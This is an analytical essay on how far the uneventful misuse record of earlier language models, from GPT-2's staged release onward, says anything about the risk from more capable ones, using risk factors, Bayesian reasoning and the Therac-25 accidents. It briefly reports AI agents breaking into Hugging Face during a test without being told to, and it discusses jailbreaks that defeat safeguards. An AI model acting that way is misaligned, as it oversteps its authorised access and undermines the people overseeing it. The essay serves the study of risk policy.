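# How far the misuse record of earlier AI models applies to newer ones

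## The quiet record of earlier models and the argument about it

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text. They can write prose and code, answer questions and, in recent versions, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers have released them to the public since 2019. Researchers, and often the developers themselves, have repeatedly warned that criminals, terrorists or hostile governments would use the next model to cause harm, and for most of that time no large-scale harm followed. Companies and governments now have to decide how much weight to give that history when they assess models far more capable than the early ones.

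In this debate, misuse means the deliberate use of an AI model by a person or group to cause harm. It excludes accidents and cases in which a model does something nobody asked for. A misuse record is what observers have seen of misuse, or of its absence, while a model was deployed, meaning available to outsiders. Unlike the tests a developer runs before release, this post-deployment evidence comes from real attackers who choose their own targets and methods. The record is "quiet" only in the sense that it contains no catastrophe, since AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, have risen.

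Researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task when they have a model as well as the tools they already had. If an intruder has a 2% chance of breaking into a company's network with a search engine and free software, and a 3% chance when they also use a model, the uplift is one percentage point. A model that only repeats what a search engine finds provides almost no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

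Developers use safeguards, measures that stop or detect misuse of a deployed model, to keep uplift from people who would misuse it. They train the model to refuse some requests, and they filter others, ban accounts and limit who gets access. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Safeguards are even weaker for an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves) anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. Misuse of these models is the hardest to prevent and trace, according to a summary of the report's 2026 edition by IISD, a policy institute. Because some of this misuse goes untraced, the record for open-weight models is incomplete.

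AI models come in generations. Models within a generation are roughly equal in capability, and the next generation at the frontier is clearly more capable. Whether the record of one generation helps with the next depends on whether the process behind it is stationary, which in statistics means that its underlying rate does not change over the period studied. Crashes at a road junction are roughly stationary if the traffic, layout and speed limit stay the same, so ten years without a serious crash are good evidence about the eleventh. If a warehouse then opens next door and large numbers of lorries use the junction all day, the underlying rate changes, and a planner can no longer rely on those ten years to predict the next one.

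### Warnings without a catastrophe

The disputed argument is that the next model is probably safe because developers have released model after model despite warnings, and no catastrophe has followed. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, described this reasoning when he moderated a panel at the paper's DealBook Summit in December 2024. He said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world" and listeners had begun to discount the predictions. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on the panel, said people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world.

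Defenders of the advocates replied that crying wolf requires a false alarm, and that the critics rarely identify one. The best-known appeals of 2023 asked for a pause in development or for more attention to the risk, and none of them predicted a date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom critics often name, forecast in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. The Victorian doctors who worried about trains feared "railway madness" among passengers, a far smaller harm than the end of the world. The defenders conceded that some groups had proposed strict rules for models so small that the thresholds look unworkable in hindsight, and that each such proposal makes the next one easier to dismiss. But they insisted that asking for precautions against a possible harm is different from predicting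 it.

The exchange confuses the credibility of the people who warn with the danger they warn about. A run of failed predictions is a good reason to trust a forecaster less, but it doesn't change what a new model can do for an attacker, so a later warning may still be right.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, made a harsher version of the charge in June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Now the company had put a model of that class on general sale with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus wrote that "the world has not ended" and described a routine of "scare, hype, release" going back seven years. His complaint concerns the companies' motives, and he still takes the risks seriously. In *What should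 we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* he argued that self-regulation had come too late and that time to prepare was running out. The two uneventful months are also weaker evidence about the general release than they seem, because only chosen partners could use the model during that time.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Marcus traces the routine to GPT-2, the oldest case, which is well documented. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and could write coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords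 or money). OpenAI withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. That August, MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

OpenAI then brought the model out in steps. A version with 124 million parameters came in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. This is staged release in its original sense, which the forum post *Staged release* explains as putting out a weaker version first and using the interval to notice problems. (The term has grown vaguer since.)

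OpenAI watched for misuse during the intervals. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted potential attackers into three tiers: people with little skill, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. They followed websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found some talk of misuse, mostly from people who understood little about the technology, but it had declined by mid-May and they found no one writing code to carry it out. They acknowledged that they could conclude very little about the top tier, since such groups are hard to observe from public forums.

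OpenAI also applied its findings from each size of GPT-2 to the next, an early example of the disputed inference. In August it wrote that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan for the full model. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had also asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI gave the small final increase as a reason for the release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies, but monitoring had found nobody doing so.

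So the inference was from one version to another in the same family that was only two to three times larger, and the researchers had measured at least one relevant ability along the way. The difference between generations can be much larger, as it was between GPT and GPT-2.

### OpenAI's case for learning from each release

Six years later, in March 2025, OpenAI made the general argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do any intellectual task that a person can, to arrive in a single leap. If that were right, experience with today's systems would be of little use when AGI arrived, and developers could only practice for it by treating those systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example of this approach. It now expects AGI to be one point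 in a series of gradually more useful systems. If so, developers can make each new system safer by studying how people use and abuse the current one.

OpenAI calls the resulting practice iterative deployment. The developer releases a system, watches what happens, strengthens the safeguards and releases the next, while the public gets time to adapt. The argument is that developers learn from each release, which is a more modest claim than that the next release is probably safe. In a passage on whether models behave as intended, OpenAI warned that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also said that some future model might be too risky for general release and might have to go to trusted users only. The company has kept to the approach, and defended it again in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) after a new model had failed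 during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected within days to the company's account of its own history. He wrote that the staged release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden leaps. He also asked, in a passage quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, what evidence there was that the caution had been disproportionate *ex ante*, given what people knew at the time. He granted that "Ex post, it prob. would have been OK", but said this did not make an immediate full release responsible. OpenAI had to decide in February 2019, before it could know that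 the next nine months would be quiet.

He also worried that OpenAI was putting the burden of proof on people who raised concerns, treating them as alarmist unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced systems. A quiet record reinforces this standard, because each new release seems to add evidence against the concerns.

Brundage was defending iterative deployment, so his disagreement with OpenAI is narrower than the headlines suggested. Others questioned the method itself. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time, and that some of OpenAI's coming systems might differ a good deal from its earlier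 ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, listed several models since GPT-2 that had felt like breaks with the past, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He supported releasing models step by step for the time being, provided developers use the steps partly to work out when to stop. He also pointed out that critics in 2019 had wanted the full GPT-2 released immediately as an open model. If a model proves more dangerous than its developer hoped, the developer can switch it off on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

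### The counter-argument in four premises

These objections reflect a suspicion that the record has been quiet because earlier models were too weak to do much harm. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an early 2025 article in Transformer, describes how companies had for some years justified releases by arguing that their models couldn't do anything very dangerous. A model that fails a biology quiz, for example, is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who designs safety evaluations, predicted in the article that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". If weakness kept the old models harmless, their harmlessness is poor evidence about a model without that weakness. The full counter-argument has four premises.

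1. The misuse record comes from models weaker than the new one. This premise is factual, and anyone with access to both can check it by giving them the same tests.
2. The risk of misuse depends on the model's capability. This premise is statistical. It concerns how often and how badly people cause harm with models of different strength, so it takes data on many models and users to support or refute it.
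3. That dependence may be steep at some point, so that a modest gain in capability brings a large gain in uplift. Researchers call such a point a capability threshold. The premise is conditional: if a model reaches that level, uplift rises much faster than before. It could be true even if no model had yet got there.
4. The new model may lie beyond that point. This is a factual matter again, but a developer often has to judge it before the facts are in.

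The argument's conclusion is that the quiet record of earlier models is weak evidence about the new model. Reaching that conclusion from the premises also requires the statistical assumption that observations made under one rate of harm are of little use for estimating another.

OpenAI would accept much of this. Its November 2019 announcement said that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as their output became more reliable and coherent, which also assumes that risk depends on capability. But OpenAI described progress as continuous, which conflicts with the idea that the next model may bring a steep rise in risk. Developers' tests have since left that possibility open in at least one field. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that three leading companies had added stronger safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that they might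 help someone create biological weapons. The evidence was more direct in computer security. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a comparison from April 2026, notes that the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 never appeared, whereas Anthropic could support its restriction of Mythos with thousands of serious software flaws that the model had already found.

Someone can accept all four premises and still favour releasing the new model, because the conclusion is only about the worth of the old record, and a model beyond the threshold might do little harm if its safeguards hold. The case for release would then have to rest on tests of the new model and its safeguards, and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute considered those tests unready. He wrote in August 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day, and that work on the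 existing ones was "helpful but insufficient".

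## What an uneventful record does and does not show

A quiet misuse record is a count of zero catastrophes. For that count to rise, someone has to attempt an attack, the model has to make a difference to the outcome, safeguards and everyone else's defences have to fail, and somebody has to notice the harm. A new model changes some of these conditions but not others, so how far the old record applies depends on which of them kept the count at zero.

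### The factors behind the rate of harm

Engineers often estimate the risk of a rare event by multiplying the factors that lead to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation for attacks by novices. It estimates the annual harm without an AI model and with the safeguarded model available, and treats the difference as the model's contribution.

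To read a misuse record this way, an analyst also has to separate safeguards from outside defences, because different people maintain them, and to add detection, because nobody can count an attack that nobody noticed. Take an imaginary model and its successor, with purely illustrative numbers:

| | Old model | New model, same safeguards | New model, better safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year that use the model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
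| Share that get past the safeguards | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Share of those in which the model's help makes serious harm possible | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those that get past outside defences | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Harmful events per year | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Share of events that someone notices and links to AI | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Events on the record per year | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |

If an old model has 0.2 recorded events a year, the chance of three years without any is about 55%. If a new model has 2 a year, the chance is about 1 in 400. No one could have predicted this tenfold rise from the old model's quiet years. But if the developer also makes the safeguards ten times harder to pass, the rate stays at 0.2, so a new model can be much more useful to attackers without being more dangerous in practice.

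In practice, the factors that determine harm seldom change one at a time. In seven of the nine kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues estimated more expected harm when attackers used the best AI then available than when they used none, and no single factor explained the increase in all seven. Because the factors multiply, a new model that doubled four of them would raise expected harm sixteenfold. The exact figures are tentative, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on them.

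The number of misuse attempts on earlier models is a partial guide to the number on a new one. Clymer and colleagues distinguish the time a would-be attacker is willing to spend from the time the attack takes. The first depends on the attacker and probably changes slowly, while the second depends on the model. Suppose a hundred people would each spend three months on an attack that takes a year, so none of them succeeds. If a new model cuts the work to two months, all of them might succeed, even though they are no more willing than before. News of the first success could then attract others. Clymer and colleagues leave out this effect by assuming a fixed number of attempts per year, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false.

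Past records could be especially useful for estimating the number of attackers. The nine security experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about quantities like this than about the chance that an attack succeeds, though probabilities also leave less room for disagreement because they cannot exceed 1.

How much the model helps does not carry over if the new one is clearly more capable. Developers have to measure it again.

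Safeguards carry over only as far as the developer reuses them, and they can get better or worse. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper updates its filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Safeguards can weaken after release because many more people then look for ways round them. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak, a method that works for any request, appeared in the middle of a deployment. The risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers needed time to carry out their plans, so a month without incidents after such a failure would be poor evidence that the safeguards were still working.

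Defences outside the model carry over best to newer models. Email filters, software updates and controls on dangerous materials work the same way whichever model an attacker uses. Improving them lowers either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does, and defenders can use AI to help, for instance by finding and fixing flaws in critical software. But a defence usually stops only a share of attacks. One that stops 99% still lets through one in a hundred, which may be tolerable at ten attacks a year and disastrous at ten thousand.

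Misuse of newer models will be detected about as well as misuse of earlier ones as long as the same people keep looking in the same places, and at present they don't see much of it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, complains of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. It points out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, relies on news reports and so inherits the biases of the news. Detection can also improve, which makes the record look worse even if the amount of harm is the same.

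### Four causes of quiet

A record with no known harm may mean that the model could not help with misuse, that safeguards or other defences worked, that nobody tried to misuse it, or that harm occurred and nobody noticed.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains some of these differences with an analogy in which the AI system is a robber who might steal a diamond. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk, is in jail, or could take it but is committed to obeying the law. Someone judging a misuse record has to consider two further possibilities: no robber has come yet, or the diamond is already gone and the owner hasn't checked.

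If the old model could not help attackers, its record stops being useful once a newer model can. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues rated arguments from inability as potentially very strong but weak in scalability, meaning they stop working for more powerful systems. They reasoned that any AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. They wanted a wide margin of safety even for a weak model, because users can make a released model more capable by adding software around it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise requires explicit measures against misuse once a model has dangerous capabilities.

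An uneventful record is more useful as evidence about a new model if the record was uneventful because safeguards worked, provided that the new model's safeguards are at least as good and that capable attackers seriously tested the old ones. Even then, attackers have more reason to keep trying if the new model would be more useful to them.

If nobody tried to misuse an earlier model, its record is mostly evidence about what attackers wanted at the time. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 found people discussing misuse but nobody building anything. They may have lacked interest or had cheaper tools. Interest can change quickly after one well-publicised success, even if the model stays the same. If harm occurred but went unseen, the record is wrong about the earlier model too.

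Developers can often tell these cases apart, but they need evidence other than the number of disasters. Tests with the safeguards switched off can show whether the model could have helped someone cause harm. Logs of blocked requests and banned accounts can show whether people tried. Thousands of serious attempts would suggest that the safeguards were needed, while a handful would suggest that hardly anyone was interested. Developers of open-weight models usually don't have these logs. To find unseen harm, investigators have to look into attacks and ask what tools the attackers used.

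### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 accidents are the hardest case for anyone who trusts an uneventful record. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays, and it gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson's *Medical Devices* explains that its predecessor, the Therac-20, could run without its computer, which only added convenience. Independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the Therac-20's beam off if anything was out of position. For the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) reused some of the earlier software, decided not to duplicate all the hardware protections, and relied on software for many of the safety functions.

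X-ray treatment needed a beam about a hundred times stronger than electron treatment did, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the energy. Without the filter, the X-ray beam could kill a patient. When an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry, a software fault made one part of the program keep the X-ray beam settings while another moved the filter out of the way.

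A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years with its Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, before the machine overdosed anyone there. On 21 March 1986, a man who was due to receive a dose of 180 rads received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. In April the machine overdosed a second patient, who died within three weeks. According to Leveson, the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and the manufacturer, AECL, had mistaken this reliability for safety.

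The same fault had been in the Therac-20 all along. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy school in Chicago, found it. Whenever a new class of students started on his Therac-20, its fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. Borger worked out that the students were triggering the bug by editing the settings in unusual ways. The protective circuits kept the beam off each time, so the bug never hurt a patient.

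The Therac-20's clean injury record was accurate, but it was due to the machine's protective circuits. Anyone who took it as evidence that the software was safe would have been badly wrong about a machine without those circuits. Leveson and Turner conclude that heavy use of software in one system does not guarantee that it will be safe in another, because safety is a property of the whole system.

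The closest equivalent in AI is a model that stays harmless behind its developer's filters and is then released with open weights. The comparison has limits. Developers have often added safeguards to new models, whereas AECL removed some. The Tyler operator also triggered the fault by accident, while people who misuse AI look for weaknesses on purpose. One case can show that a long clean record may mislead, but not how often.

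Borger's blown fuses were near misses, and they had been signs of the fault since the centre acquired the machine. The equivalents for AI models are blocked requests and failed attacks, which can show that danger is rising even when no disaster has happened.

The other detail is that some harm went unrecognised. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment, and the hospital wrote to AECL. The company dismissed the report on the grounds that its machine could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been "no other instances of similar damage". Yet it had modified that same machine in September because of an overdose at a hospital in Hamilton, Ontario. The Yakima staff put the injury down to "cause unknown" and recognised it as an overdose only about a year later, after a second one.

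Detection that works for ordinary events can also fail for an extreme one. At Tyler, the dose overwhelmed the sensors, so the display wrongly showed that the patient had received far too little radiation.

### Three hypotheses and three quiet years

An analyst can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much a quiet record proves. The analyst starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and multiplies it by the chance of the observed record if that hypothesis were true (the likelihood). Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the updated probability of each hypothesis (the posterior).

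Suppose an analyst considers three hypotheses equally likely before taking into account three years without a catastrophe. Under constant risk, catastrophes occur independently at a rate of 0.2 a year, whichever models are in use. Under no risk, no model will ever cause one. Under the threshold hypothesis, models are harmless up to some level of capability and dangerous above it, and no model has reached that level. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is e^(−0.2 × 3), or about 0.55, under constant risk and 1 under the other two hypotheses.

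| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of three quiet years | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 33% | 0.55 | 22% |
| No risk | 33% | 1 | 39% |
| Threshold not yet reached | 33% | 1 | 39% |

So the record is evidence against constant risk, whose probability falls by about a third, but it cannot distinguish no risk from a threshold. After ten quiet years, constant risk would have a probability of 6%, and the other two 47% each. If one person starts out thinking no risk is eight times as likely as a threshold and another thinks the reverse, they will disagree just as much after thirty quiet years below the threshold.

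Poor detection weakens even the conclusions that an uneventful record can support. If observers would have noticed only half of all events, the likelihood of a blank record under constant risk rises to 0.74, and the posterior probability of constant risk is 27% instead of 22%.

How three quiet years change the expected number of events depends on whether the new model is above the threshold. Suppose that models above it would cause 2 events a year. For a new model below the threshold, the quiet years reduce the expected number from about 0.07 a year to 0.04. For a model above it, they increase the expected number from 0.73 to 0.83, because they make constant risk less likely and the threshold hypothesis more likely. The increase is small, and it depends on the three hypotheses being the only candidates. Still, the example shows that a quiet record may offer no reassurance about a model above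 the threshold.

A statistician could instead estimate a single rate and give the older years less weight, but to choose that weight they would first need a view about how similar the older and newer models are.

### Evidence against a threshold

Sceptics may object that nothing could refute the threshold hypothesis, and this is a fair complaint about any version that doesn't specify where the threshold is. If this year's model does no harm, a believer can say that the threshold lies beyond next year's, and then say the same thing again. Such a version fits every quiet record equally well, so no quiet record can support it over the no-risk view.

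Believers in the threshold hypothesis should commit in advance to where the threshold might be, so that an uneventful record can count against it. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 40% chance and divides it equally among the next four model generations, 10% each. If one generation passes quietly, in conditions under which harm would have occurred and someone would have noticed, its 10% is ruled out. That leaves the hypothesis with 30 of the remaining 90 percentage points, or a 33% chance. After two more such generations, the chance is 14%. Someone who moves the threshold each time and stays at 40% is violating the rules of probability.

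An uneventful record for one generation of models is evidence against a threshold only if other explanations for it are unlikely. Capable open-weight models would give the best test. Researchers could run trials to confirm that such a model gives real help with a harmful task, which would rule out inability as an explanation. Safeguards could not explain the record either, because users can remove them. Investigators would also need to examine attacks and failed attempts closely enough to recognise the use of AI, and for long enough that slow plans had time to mature.

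If there were still no visible events under these conditions, the threshold hypothesis would quickly become less likely. In the example above, one year without visible events from a model that should have caused 2 would cut the hypothesis's probability from 39% to under 9% and raise the probability of no risk to 63%. The remaining explanations would be that very few people want to cause such harm or that outside defences stop them, and both have a fair chance of still holding for the next generation of models. Uplift might still have risen sharply, but that would matter less.

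A sharp rise in uplift would also become less plausible if trials across several generations of models showed it growing slowly and steadily. Serious harm from models well below the proposed threshold would show that the threshold was too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its true value is zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until better measurements resolved the doubt. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. They applied the term to AI systems that turn against their developers' intentions, but it also fits the question of whether misuse risk is absent or appears only above a capability threshold. Tests of what a new model enables people to do might answer that question,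 but a longer record of models below the threshold cannot.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also object more broadly to discarding past experience. They expect AI to follow the course of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think both benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use, so a sudden improvement in a model need not have a sudden effect on the world.

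They also think that the main defences against misuse have to sit outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a criminal. Filters, browser warnings and staff training stop phishing regardless of who or what wrote the message, and people have improved these defences over decades against human attackers. The essay similarly argues that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment work in both cases. If this is right, much of what kept the record uneventful will still be in place when the next model is released.

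The argument from slow adoption is the weaker of the essay's two arguments for misuse. Much of the essay's evidence concerns hospitals, insurers and other organisations that move slowly because regulators watch them and mistakes are expensive. A criminal group has no regulator and can accept frequent failure. How widely AI is adopted also matters less for catastrophic misuse, because a few early users would be enough to cause it.

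The argument from outside defences is stronger, because those defences don't depend on the model. It is weaker if a model increases the number or skill of attackers. Controls on materials are effective against bioterrorism partly because few people know enough to reach the point of needing the materials. If a model supplied that knowledge, more people would try to get the materials, and some might also learn how to get round the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor list a sudden increase in what attackers can do, including help for bioterrorists, among the events that society should prepare for. Their main policy is resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

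They also do not treat the uneventful years as a statistical measure of safety. They argue that AI risk has no useful reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability, as an insurer does with car accidents. They take from the past only a general pattern of slow adoption and gradual adaptation. This pattern supports the expectation that defences will have time to adjust, but it does not provide a figure for the risk of a particular model.

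Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. In 2025 they had expected the technology to favour defenders in that field. They now consider it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they call for urgent action. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) repeats that human and organisational change sets the pace, but it also calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, which weakens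 the case for relying on resilience already in place.

Kapoor and Narayanan still defend a "continuity hypothesis", the idea that trouble becomes visible while the harm is small. They find support for it in several 2026 incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, so the public learned of the problem early. Nobody had told the agents to attack, so this was not misuse, but the hypothesis could apply to misuse as well.

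If risk grows gradually, a quiet record is more informative than the threshold hypothesis implies. If the risk had started at 0.1 events a year and doubled annually, the chance of three quiet years would be about 50%, so the quiet would be slightly stronger evidence against this pattern than against constant risk. Under gradual growth, small harms would also be a warning of larger ones, and AI-assisted cyberattacks did rise in 2026. Gradual growth is more plausible for computer crime, where many minor intrusions can come before a major one, than for biological weapons, where the first successful attack might be the first sign that anyone had been trying.

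## Why uplift might rise sharply at a capability threshold

Uplift can rise steeply even if models improve at a steady pace, because a small improvement in a model's skill can make a large difference to whether an attack succeeds, who can carry it out or how often they can try. Several mechanisms could have this effect, though each has limits that would make the rise smaller or more gradual.

### Tasks that fail if any step fails

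Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. If each step has the same chance of success, the chance of completing the attack is that figure raised to the tenth power. At 50% per step, the attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If a model raises the figure to 90% per step, the attack succeeds about 35% of the time. Less than doubling the success rate per step therefore raises the overall success rate more than 350-fold.

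The middle column of this table shows how the increase builds up. The last column shows the same attack if one of the ten steps stays at 5% because AI does not help with it.

| Success at each step AI helps with | Overall success, AI helps with all ten | Overall success, one step stuck at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 35% | 1.9% |
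| 99% | 90% | 4.6% |

If an attack has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and AI helps with each one, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 60% raises the overall success rate by half a percentage point, from 0.1% to 0.6%. Going from 80% to 90% per step raises it by 24 points. A count of completed attacks would therefore show very little of the early improvement. At a 0.1% success rate, there is a 90% chance that a hundred attempts all fail.

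*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a model can finish. If the model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p). A model that is right 90% of the time therefore has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9% about 693. The last improvement is less than one percentage point and would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

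The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and had them keep a running total as words came up. The models had a complete plan and all the knowledge they needed, but their accuracy still fell as the task went on, partly because they made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Seeing earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. Long tasks remained difficult for the AI agents tested in *SkillHorizon* (2026), which completed an average of 90% of their goals on the smallest workloads and 47% on the largest.

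Retries make the curve less steep. If an attacker can try each of the ten steps three times, raising the success rate of a single try from 50% to 90% raises overall success from 26% to 99%, less than a fourfold increase. The argument for a sharp rise is therefore strongest for attacks in which one mistake ends the attempt, for example because it alerts the defenders or uses up something the attacker cannot replace.

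### What bottlenecks rule out

Sceptics reply that AI rarely helps with every step. In the last column of the table, the success rate rises from 50% to 90% on nine steps but stays at 5% on the tenth. Overall success rises about 200-fold, but only to 1.9%. Even a 100% success rate on the other nine steps would raise it only to 5%.

This is a strong reply to the claim that a better model would make any given attacker likely to succeed. It is a weaker reply to the claim that a better model would cause more harm, because harm also depends on the number of attempts. With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successes rises from about 0.001 to 0.19, so most years would still have none. With 10,000 attempts a year, it rises from about 1 to 194.

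Researchers therefore try to find the bottlenecks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) divides attacks into phases and uses past cases and experts' cost estimates to identify which phases hold attackers back. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 commentary from a Washington think tank, compares fields and describes materials and laboratory work as the main obstacles in biology. Trials in biology have found clearer gains in written plans than in finished laboratory work. Cyberattacks have fewer obstacles of this kind because attackers can carry out whole operations online.

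A later model could also ease the bottleneck. If it raised the success rate of the difficult step from 5% to 50%, overall success would go from 1.9% to 19%, a tenfold rise from progress on a single step. The earlier models would have caused few successful attacks, but they would have contributed to this rise by making the other nine steps easier. Murray and colleagues often found this idea in the reasons their simulated experts gave for their estimates of cyber risk. Several of the experts pointed to narrow bottlenecks that, once passed, would make attackers far more capable. The experts were language models playing the part of specialists, so this is only a plausible suggestion.

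Attackers can sometimes get around a bottleneck by using another method instead. If two independent methods would each complete a step, with probabilities A and B, the chance that at least one works is A + B − AB. If the first method works 5% of the time, adding one that works 30% of the time raises the step's chance of success to about 34%, and that of the whole attack in the example to 13%. The model only has to help the attacker find or use the second method.

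Finally, people differ in which steps they find hard. An insider at a well-equipped laboratory already has materials and equipment that a novice would struggle to get. That person may have only the nine steps that AI improves left to do, with a 39% chance of completing them all. The bottleneck objection therefore applies most strongly to novices who work alone.

### When the model overtakes its user

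Uplift is measured against what a person could already do, so a model that is worse than its user at every step provides hardly any. In the simplest case, the person and the model together succeed at each step as often as the better of the two would alone. Someone who succeeds at 70% of steps then gains nothing from a model that succeeds at 50%, 60% or 70%, and their chance of completing a ten-step attack stays at 2.8%. A model that succeeds at 90% raises that chance to 35%. Uplift for this person is therefore zero until the model exceeds their own success rate, after which uplift rises quickly.

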